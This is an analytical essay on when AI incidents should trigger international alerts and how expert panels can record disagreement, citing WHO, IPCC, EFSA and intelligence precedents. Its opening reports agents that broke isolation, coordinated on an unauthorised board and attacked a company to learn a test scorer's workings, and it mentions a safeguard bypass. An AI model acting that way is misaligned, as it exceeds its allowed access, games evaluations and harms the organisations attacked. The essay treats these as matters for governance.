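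On 26 August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

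The table applies the April criteria to these reports.

| Criterion | Met? | Earliest that outsiders could have known |
|---|---|---|
| AI was a cause | Yes | 20 July, if OpenAI had told them at once |
| In scope | Yes | 20 July, on the same condition |
| Immediate trigger | Arguably, for loss of control | 20 July, on the same condition |
| Part of a pattern | Probably | 30 July |
| Severe harm | Apparently not | Not applicable |
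| Spread across borders | Unclear | Unclear |
| Irreversible harm with effects abroad | Unclear | Unclear |
| Near miss relevant to others | Partly | 30 July |

The outcome depends mostly on the loss-of-control trigger. Until 20 July OpenAI could not have confirmed that it was able to stop the agents, because it did not know that they were attacking anyone. On this reading the attack met the trigger as soon as it began, nine days before anyone could have escalated it. OpenAI's defenders could reply that it was able to switch the agents off at any time but had no reason to. The framework's wording supports the stricter reading because it requires a "confirmed" ability to intervene, but the outcome should not depend so heavily on one adjective.

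On 30 July a competitor, Anthropic, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). This disclosure was evidence of a pattern that neither company could have seen in its own records. Gomez and colleagues had expected this problem, and concluded that only a central body with data from several developers could match such incidents.

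Even if the loss-of-control trigger does not apply, there is still a good case for an alert because the same failure evidently affects other developers. However, we can only guess whether the attack could have done severe harm if it had gone further.

Hugging Face's customers could learn about a break-in five days after it started, but apparently not who was behind it. A foreign government that wanted an independent account of the agents' behaviour had to wait 46 days. Senate Bill 53 might not have required an earlier report. Its loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury, though a separate category covers models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. The UN Panel has since written a brief on the incident, and in September the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents.

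### How the WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations, which are binding, require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human flu. Gomez and colleagues took this list as a precedent for their immediate triggers. For other events, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment if it judges that at least two of these criteria are met: the impact is serious, the event is unusual, it is likely to spread internationally, or it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

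The WHO's Director-General can then declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The regulations define this as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. A committee of outside experts advises on whether the event qualifies. The Director-General makes the decision alone, but must consider the committee's advice, information from the affected country, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and international traffic. The temporary recommendations that follow do not bind governments, and they expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

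Until recently there was only one level of emergency. Amendments adopted in 2024, which took effect for most countries in September 2025, added a "pandemic emergency" above it. To declare one, the Director-General must find that a communicable disease meets four conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
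- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society.

A high risk is enough for the first three, so the Director-General doesn't have to wait for hospitals to fill up. An AI threshold could use the same wording to let a government act on strong evidence that harm was coming.

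### Mpox, July 2022

In January 2020 the committee's members were divided over whether the new coronavirus was an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited a week before declaring one, by which time the WHO's count of confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818.

In 2022 Tedros declared mpox an emergency without the committee's support, the first time a Director-General had done so. The committee first met on 23 June, when countries had reported 3,040 cases, and advised against a declaration. It met again on 21 July but could not reach a consensus. Tedros told reporters that nine members were against a declaration and six were in favour. He declared the emergency on 23 July, when 75 countries and territories had reported more than 16,000 cases and five deaths.

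The WHO published the arguments on both sides without naming the members who made them. Supporters of a declaration said the outbreak met all the legal criteria, cases were rising and probably undercounted, and nobody fully understood how the virus was spreading. Opponents said the WHO still rated the global risk as moderate and the disease seemed mild. They noted that nearly all the cases were among men who have sex with men, so targeted measures could still stop the outbreak. They also feared that a declaration would increase stigma and create demand for vaccines among people at little risk.

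Several of these arguments were about the effects of a declaration, so more data on the virus would not have settled them. Tedros also gave his reasons in public, including that the evidence was insufficient and left many unknowns. New cases peaked in August, and he ended the emergency in May 2023. The decline doesn't prove he was right, because cases might have fallen anyway as people changed their behaviour and those most exposed became immune. But anyone who thought he was wrong could see which argument he had rejected.

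### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, the US government suspended access to two AI models without having published a threshold for doing so. Rasser describes this emergency action as a form of capture. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

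Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available to a smaller group.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which someone used the technique to find a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

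Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government disputed that it had acted on little evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Without a published evaluation, outsiders can't tell whose account is more accurate.

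### Was it legal?

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if those exports pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

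The department has often sent "is informed" letters like this one to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes. It does not normally publish them, and the public could read this one only because Bloomberg printed it on 16 June.

The order's scope was unprecedented. It relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, but covered foreign nationals from every country. It also treated access to a model as an export, although users of Fable 5 receive only answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

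Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that a foreign rival could send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the regulations already exempt compiled software released to a foreigner inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay finds the legal basis "novel and uncertain". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic, calling the authority plausible but the facts murky. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down.

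### The reversal

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Reuters, in The Straits Times) and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* (Frenkel and Swanson) both quote his letter as saying that neither model needed a licence any longer. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) also reported that the department had lifted the limits after reviewing its security concerns. S&P Global later called the reversal partial, which does not match the letter as quoted.

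In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

The government thus used the graded responses in reverse order, first suspending both models, then restricting one to vetted users, and finally accepting monitoring and information. It may have had reason to start with the strictest one, since a technique that gave everyone Mythos-level hacking ability would justify acting within hours. But by Anthropic's account, the bypass met none of the immediate triggers in the April framework and would have led to an alert at most. When OpenAI's agents attacked a real company a month later, the government does not seem to have issued a comparable order. OpenAI chose its own response,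 which included a two-week pause in some training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The suspension also caused the kinds of harm that critics of precaution worry about. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that it hurt people using the models to defend against cyberattacks, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer, pointed out that only ten days before the suspension, the White House had chosen voluntary reviews of new models and said it was not introducing compulsory licensing.

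### What a published threshold would have contained

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick a list of questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what standards and evidentiary thresholds the department had applied, whether other models had the same capability, and whether officials had tested every model against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, what would end the order, and who would decide. With a published threshold, they would have had most of these answers before the order went out.

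Other developers have to guess what would lead the government to act. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to vetted partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the government "picking the customers". Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary process. That may make them more cautious, but they still don't know which capability to be cautious about. Tucker and colleagues cite the suspension as a reckless intervention that rested on executive discretion instead of a process set out in law.

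The strongest defence of the department is that publishing its evidence could have shown attackers how to bypass the safeguards. This justifies keeping the technique secret, but a government can say which capability it will not tolerate without explaining how to unlock it. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials have identified the technical features that concern them, the department could publish such a limit through 0Y521, an existing holding category in export controls.

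A government also needs to be able to act on a danger that its published threshold does not cover. In such cases, it could borrow the WHO's use of automatic expiry. An official could suspend a model immediately on secret evidence, but the order would lapse after 14 days unless a named minister published the criterion the model had met and the conditions for lifting the suspension. Under that rule, the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have needed a published justification by 26 June, the day Lutnick began to relax it.

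## How can disagreement among experts be recorded?

A government that publishes a threshold and its reasons also has to show how much the experts behind it agreed. When the WHO's committee split over mpox in 2022, outsiders could judge the final decision because the WHO had published the arguments on both sides. But many expert bodies publish only an agreed statement or a single figure.

### Nine experts and a 5% threshold

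Suppose nine experts estimate the chance that a new model will help someone carry out a mass poisoning within a year. Seven say 1% and two say 20%. Suppose also that the government has promised to restrict any model whose risk exceeds 5%.

The government does nothing if it uses the median (the middle of the nine estimates), which is 1%, but it restricts the model if it uses the mean, which is (7 × 1 + 2 × 20) / 9, or 5.2%.

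Neither the median nor the mean is a safe guide. The median would still be 1% even if the two pessimists were certain of an attack. The mean depends on who is on the panel, since adding one more expert at 1% would lower it to 4.8%, below the threshold. The mean of around 5% also isn't close to any panel member's own estimate.

Now suppose the two write a page explaining their estimate. The seven relied on a trial in which volunteers with the model's help failed at a key laboratory step. The two object that the volunteers had only two days, while a real attacker would have months. Both sides agree to change their estimates if a longer trial proves them wrong: the two will come down to about 1% if volunteers still fail after eight weeks, and the seven will go up to about 20% if they succeed. The minister can then hold back the release for eight weeks and pay for a longer trial, an option that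 was not apparent from the two numbers alone.

The right response depends on what the page says. If the two counted any attack that kills ten people, while the seven counted only attacks that kill a thousand, they might not disagree about the world at all, and the panel should publish an estimate for each definition. If the two believe the chance is 3% but gave a higher figure because they consider a missed attack much worse than a needless restriction, the panel should ask them for the 3% figure, because that value judgement belongs to the government.

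### Words with fixed meanings

Calibrated language is a set of fixed words for likelihood and confidence, each tied to a defined range or grade of evidence. The best-known version is from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks authors to grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They use these grades to assign a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". If they can also estimate an outcome's probability, they may use one of seven likelihood terms.

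| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These words stop one author from using "likely" to mean what another means by "possible". But they are too coarse for the nine experts, who could all agree that the attack is "unlikely" even though their estimates fall on opposite sides of the government's threshold. If the statement added "low agreement", the minister would know that the experts disagreed but not what about. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend giving a full range or distribution instead of a term when there is enough information. They also require the chapter to include a "traceable account" of how its authors weighed the evidence.

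They warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. As one remedy, they suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. An AI panel could do this with almost no extra work, and could publish the first estimates beside the final ones so that readers can see how much they changed during the discussion.

Calibrated language can also make sentences hard to read. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), a set of slides by the IPCC's chair, gives an example of its "over-enthusiastic" use in an earlier report. The report describes emissions levels as not consistent with pathways that are "at least about as likely as not" to limit warming to 2°C.

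### Line-by-line approval and the right to differ

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments have to endorse them, and the procedure differs for each part (IPCC, 2013). Governments "accept" the long chapters as a whole, which means they consider the chapters balanced and comprehensive but have not negotiated the text. They "approve" the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a meeting where the scientists check that each sentence still matches the chapters.

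*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits line-by-line approval with securing political support from all 195 participating governments. But it also slows the process, subjects a scientific text to political negotiation, and may let governments soften passages they dislike. An assessment that governments don't support can fail altogether. More than 400 experts worked on a global review of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008, but several major countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, rejected it.

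The IPCC has rules for recording disagreement, so a single objector cannot silence everyone else. Its principles require it to try its best to reach consensus (IPCC, 2013). If it fails to agree on a report, it must explain the differing views and record them if anyone asks. Scientific differences go into the report itself, and differences over policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting. Authors must also identify competing views that have significant scientific or technical support, together with the arguments for them.

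Skea's slides show how governments have used the right to differ. In the 2007 report on cutting emissions, a footnote records that Austria "could not agree" with a statement that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030, but gives no reason. Tuvalu disputed a reference in the same report to the "low costs" of forest projects, and its footnote is more useful because it cites a page of the full report that shows costs rising significantly. In 2018 Saudi Arabia objected that the report on 1.5°C of warming discussed national climate pledges, which it said were outside the agreed scope. The United States declared that its acceptance did not imply endorsement of any specific finding, but did not identify any errors to correct.

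All four are objections by governments. Experts can have their differences described in the chapters, but Hulme notes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that the formal option of a minority report on a summary is rarely used. The fullest record of disagreement is in the drafts, reviewers' comments and authors' replies, which the IPCC puts on its website after a report is accepted. Researchers can trace almost any dispute through these files, but doing so takes too long for a busy minister.

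### What the 2007 sea-level figures left out

The IPCC's 2007 summary of climate science projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues objected that this range left out the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica would start to slide into the sea faster. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The IPCC left this possibility out because the models could not reproduce the rapid processes already visible. As a result, the upper limit was lower than in the previous report and the uncertainty looked smaller, even though observations were giving more reason to worry.

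The chapters did discuss these limits, but in the passages that Grist reprinted, Oppenheimer and colleagues say that such caveats are often cryptic or missing in the summaries. They attribute this to the drive for consensus, which favours the outcomes that everyone expects. They cite earlier assessments of the ozone layer, which played down chemical reactions that most researchers had dismissed. Those reactions later turned out to explain the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985.

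Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group, and her colleagues called several of the claims misleading in a letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They pointed to sentences in the summary that mentioned the risk from ice sheets. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that people quote the numbers in a prominent table and ignore the words around them. People had often cited the 59-centimetre maximum in public without qualification.

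Consensus was probably not the only reason the report gave no figure for West Antarctica. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed scientists and studied IPCC documents to find out why. They concluded that new information had made the report's authors less certain, but that the selection of authors and the way the writing groups worked together also mattered (abstract posted in Curry 2012, *On the rapid disintegration of projections*).

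By 2021 the IPCC had changed its approach. According to RealClimate (2021), its new report says that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" under very high emissions, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. The change does not prove that the IPCC misjudged the evidence it had in 2007. But an engineer who designed a sea wall for 59 centimetres would have relied on a limit the IPCC knew was incomplete. An AI panel should therefore print an extreme estimate next to the main one, as a number if possible, because readers are likely to miss it in a later paragraph.

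### Minority opinions on food

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on risks in food. Under the EU's General Food Law of 2002, EFSA's scientific panels decide by majority and must record minority opinions, which EFSA must include when it publishes the result. A panel can therefore finish its work without full agreement, and members who disagree can still explain their reasons.

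In 2009 two EFSA panels concluded that certain antibiotic-resistance genes in modified plants were unlikely to harm people or the environment. Two members disagreed, and EFSA published their views with the main opinion. The European Commission then approved a modified potato that carried one of the genes. The EU's General Court annulled the approval in 2013 because the Commission had not consulted the committees of national representatives again after the 2009 opinion. The judges observed that this opinion, with its minority views, expressed more uncertainty than the earlier ones, so the committees might have reached a different result.

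The law also covers disagreements between institutions. If EFSA and another EU or national body differ substantially over the science, they must either resolve the difference or publish a joint document that identifies the contentious issues and the uncertainties in the data. In 2023 EFSA set a limit for daily dietary intake of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, that was 20,000 times lower than its 2015 limit. The European Medicines Agency objected that EFSA had based the new limit on a change in mouse immune cells that nobody had shown to cause disease. The two agencies published an account of their differences, which shows that they disagree about what counts as evidence of harm. Government AI institutes could follow the same rule when they test a model and reach opposite conclusions.

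### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies. An agency that disagrees with part of it can have its view printed in the text, under its own name.

In October 2002 most of the agencies concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research found the evidence inadequate. The majority had relied partly on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which they thought were for machines that enrich uranium. The bureau agreed with Department of Energy specialists that the tubes were poorly suited to this, and thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets. In an annex, it also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

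The estimate was secret, but a few days later the government released a public version, which stated that "all intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons". It mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but left out their agency and their reasons. The public therefore read that the experts agreed, when the secret estimate showed that they did not. That same month Congress authorised the use of force.

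American inspectors reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The bureau had been right about that, but it had not dissented from the judgement, also mistaken, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The case shows that a dissent can disappear when officials shorten a document for publication, but it does not show that dissenters are usually right. A framework for AI should require every summary of a finding, including a press release, to mention any recorded dissent.

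### Asking experts for numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured method for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements. It suits questions with little data, including many about AI.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise their answers. In an early test, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but after several rounds the highest was about twice the lowest.

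Anonymity in a Delphi exercise keeps a famous professor from overawing the other experts. But experts may still move towards the group because they dislike standing out, and convergence alone can't show whether they have learned something or given in. Publishing only the last round can hide as much disagreement as negotiated wording does. The organisers should publish every round, with the reasons experts gave for changing or keeping their answers.

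Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well in a test. Each expert first answers questions whose answers the organisers already know or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value only 5% of the time and above the high value only 5% of the time.

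With 20 questions, the truth should fall below the low value about once, above the high value about once, and about nine times in each of the two intervals between them. An expert with exactly this pattern gets a calibration score of 1. If the truth falls outside the range twice at each end, the score is about 0.6, because bad luck could easily explain the difference. If it falls outside five times at each end, the expert's ranges are far too narrow and the score is about 0.0001. The organisers multiply the score by a measure of how informative the ranges are and use the result as the expert's weight, so nobody can get a high weight by giving absurdly wide ranges. Anyone with a calibration score below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.

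In the invented example, the mean exceeds 5% if the two pessimists have more than 21% of the total weight, and equal weights give them 22%. Weighting the experts by their performance on a test could move the mean in either direction, but the minister would at least know that the result was based on how well they had done. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in 2017 and found that performance-based weights were usually better than equal weights at predicting answers that hadn't been used to set the weights. Ice-sheet specialists who took part in such an exercise gave a 90% range that included a sea-level rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 under high emissions, which supplied what Oppenheimer and colleagues had found missing in 2007.

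Good test questions are hard to find for AI. A panel could ask experts to predict in how many of ten runs the next model will complete a simulated network attack, and check their answers within months. But an expert who predicts hacking test results well may not judge the risk of epidemics as well. The weighted result is also a single number that doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, so a panel that uses Cooke's method should also publish each expert's estimate and reasons.

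### What a useful record contains

A dissenting view is an expert's disagreement with a finding, published with its reasons. The expert may be named or unnamed. A useful record of one contains:

- the claim in dispute, in the exact words of the finding;
- the type of dispute, which may be about data, a model, a definition or a value;
- the reasons, with the evidence for them;
- the evidence that would change the dissenters' minds, and the majority's.

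Austria's footnote contains only the claim, while Tuvalu's adds a reason. The State Department's dissent had a claim, a type and detailed reasons, but did not commit either side to changing its mind if inspectors found nothing. That commitment is the easiest item for dissenters to leave out and the most directly useful to a government.

The type of dispute matters because each type needs a different response.

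| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Does a two-day laboratory trial tell us anything about an attacker with months to spare? | Run a longer trial |
| Model | Does an attacker who fails at one stage give up or try again? | Check both assumptions against past cases |
| Definition | Do ten deaths count as a catastrophe? | Publish an estimate for each definition |
| Value | Is a useful model worth a 1% chance of disaster? | Leave the choice to a government, which gives its reasons |

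Disputes over models are easy to mistake for disputes over data. Hulme cites an experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues in which 29 teams analysed the same records to see whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams differed in how they analysed the data, so more data would not necessarily have led them to agree.

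### What happens when experts disagree in public?

Officials often fear that admitting to expert disagreement will make people stop listening, and some evidence supports this fear. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) ran a survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans and varied how much scientists were said to agree about an environmental problem. Even modest dissent reduced support for a policy to address the problem.

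Uncertainty itself seems to do less damage. In five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) showed people facts about subjects such as unemployment and climate change, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements, such as saying that the figure could be higher or lower, caused most of the fall, while numerical ranges caused little or none.

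Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on uncertainty in science communication and found that disagreement among experts was the kind of uncertainty most likely to have negative effects. This is compatible with van der Bles and colleagues' reassuring result, which concerned a range from a single source. An AI panel that publishes a dissent instead of a range can't count on that result.

If experts really do disagree about a danger, people have good reason to be less sure that a costly measure is worthwhile, so a fall in support isn't always a mistake. Sounding too certain can also be worse than admitting doubt. Batteux and colleagues (2022) gave just over 300 British adults either a confident or a cautious announcement about Covid vaccines, then told them that the vaccines worked less well than expected. Trust fell further among those who had read the confident announcement. This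 was a single online study about vaccines, so it offers only modest support for publishing dissent about AI. None of these experiments tested ministers or their advisers, who would be the main readers of an AI panel's dissents.

### False balance

If a report gives two experts as much space as the seven who disagree with them, readers may conclude that the field is evenly split. Stating how many experts hold each view may not prevent this. Koehler (2016) told participants how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Participants who also read one comment from each side were worse at telling the issues on which economists largely agreed from those on which they were divided, even with the numbers in front of them.

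A panel needs a test for which dissents to print. The IPCC's rule is a reasonable start. It requires authors to record views they cannot reconcile with the consensus, provided the views are "scientifically or technically valid". The majority should not apply this test alone, because the majority could reject a dissent merely for being embarrassing. The IPCC appoints review editors who did not write the chapter, and an AI panel could give similar editors the final say. The sentence that introduces a dissent should also state how many members hold each view. The panel should show the draft to a few officials and ask how divided they think the experts are.

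### Dissent as a delaying tactic

In 1969 an executive at an American tobacco company wrote that "doubt is our product". Companies that want to avoid an AI threshold could likewise use a published dissent to create doubt. Hulme notes that people who expect science to be unanimous may think any minority view discredits a finding.

But a consensus rule gives objectors even more power to delay, because they can block a decision instead of just criticising it. By May 2025 the IPCC had failed in three sessions to agree a timetable for its next set of reports, according to Skea. The decision was still pending in 2026, according to a speech reported by PINA, a Pacific news service. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* describes the uncertainty as stressful for IPCC authors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* says some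 delegations also pressed for edits that weakened or removed scientific wording governments had previously accepted.

Some countries ask for more time for reasons other than stalling. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records that some countries wanted the reports early enough to inform the next review of climate action under the UN climate convention. Others feared that a tight schedule would shut out developing countries, which have fewer people to review drafts.

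An AI panel could address both concerns by setting its publication date in advance and letting dissenters add their views without delaying the report. Members who miss the deadline or need more time to consult in their own countries could publish an addendum within a set period. If governments have also decided in advance how estimates are combined, a dissent could lead them to review a measure but would not automatically suspend it.

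### Pressure on named dissenters

Hansen (2007) suspected that climate scientists were penalized for sounding alarmed. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who disputed this as more authoritative, and he believed that those who played down the danger were more successful at winning research funds. This was his impression, and he did not measure it. But the same worry applies to AI, where an expert may depend on a developer for a salary or for access to its models. The pressure can also come from colleagues, and it can affect experts who think the danger is exaggerated.

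Existing institutions protect dissenters to different degrees. American intelligence dissents carry the name of the agency but not the analyst. The WHO published its committee's arguments on mpox without attributing them to anyone, and Delphi participants do not know who gave which answer. But readers can't check for conflicts of interest without knowing who is speaking. In a small field, they may be able to guess who made an argument even when it is published without a name.

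Members of an AI panel should be able to publish a dissent with or without their name. If a dissent is anonymous, the secretariat should confirm that its author sits on the panel and publish any relevant financial interest in general terms, such as "employed by a developer". Fixed terms would prevent a government or company from having a member removed for dissenting. Either could still refuse to renominate the member, so the panel should publish its reasons whenever it denies a dissenter a second term.

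## Do the international AI assessments publish their disagreements?

Both international AI assessments have committed to recording disagreement. The Safety Report's written procedures allow for dissenting views, and the UN Panel says its mandate includes documenting disagreement. But the summaries that most ministers are likely to read tend to present disputes as a wide range or as something that "some experts" believe.

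### Who has the last word on the Safety Report

The British government commissioned the Safety Report and chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. A team of more than 30 wrote the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review, in which outside specialists commented on early drafts and the Expert Advisory Panel of senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations then reviewed a combined draft. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all develop the kind of models the report assesses. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer could block a passage.

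As Chair, Bengio can overrule everyone else. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gives him ultimate responsibility for the report and "final decision-making authority". The members of the Expert Advisory Panel, whom governments and international organisations nominate, only advise him on the text, though the UK government (2025) says they agreed the procedures with him.

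The 2026 edition nevertheless carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government. Such disclaimers are common in jointly written work, but this one means that readers can't attribute a finding to anyone in particular or assume that an expert who raised no public objection agrees with it.

The same procedures, which the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarises, also cover dissent. The report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and present the debate objectively. Contributors should try to reach a consensus, and if they still differ, dissenting views "can be noted in the report". This is weaker than the rule for the EU's food safety panels, which must record minority opinions. The Chair, whose text the dissenter is objecting to, has the final say.

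The procedures covered only the two versions of the first report, and the government was supposed to review and update them before any later report. The government's log of changes up to July 2025 lists new advisory panel members but no new procedures. It is also unclear whether anyone has used the option to dissent.

An interim version of the report came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with a shorter update in between. Britain provides the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home.

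### "Slow or plateau" or "accelerate dramatically"

The 2025 edition reported that experts differed greatly over how likely people were to lose control of AI within several years. Some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe. A minister can learn from this roughly what the positions are, but not how many experts hold each one or what evidence would change their minds.

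The future pace of AI progress is also disputed. In 2025 the writers said it could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 progress could "slow or plateau", continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically". That range still covers almost every possibility, but they have added reasons for it. A shortage of data or energy might slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research might accelerate it. Bengio and colleagues also drew on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

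The sentence also fits two very different groups of experts. Nine experts might all think that a slowdown, steady progress and acceleration are equally likely. Or three might be sure of a slowdown, three of steady progress and three of acceleration. The first group shares the same uncertainty, while the second disagrees, and a government should respond to them differently. It can only prepare for every outcome if the experts are all uncertain. If they disagree, it can ask each side what it expects to see within a year, and then check who was right.

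### A panel without published rules

The UN Panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended them and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March. Members serve in a personal capacity, and neither governments nor the UN staff who support the work approve the findings.

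The members therefore have the last word together, so how they decide matters. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the founding resolution did not say how the Panel should arrive at its rules of procedure. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules and then administer them, whereas at the IPCC a meeting of all the member states decides such rules.

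The Panel does not appear to have published any rules since. The FAQ says members must disclose conflicts of interest but does not explain what happens when they disagree. For a panel of 40, "consensus" could mean that everyone accepts a sentence, that 27 do, or that nobody objected before a deadline.

### "Broad, but not unilateral, agreement"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 120 days after its first meeting. In the opening pages, the Panel describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". In the disclaimer underneath, it describes the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

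The disclaimer does not specify which points some members doubted, or how many members had doubts. The executive summary contains a warning that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Two members could both accept that sentence even if one put the chance of catastrophe at one in three and the other at one in 10,000.

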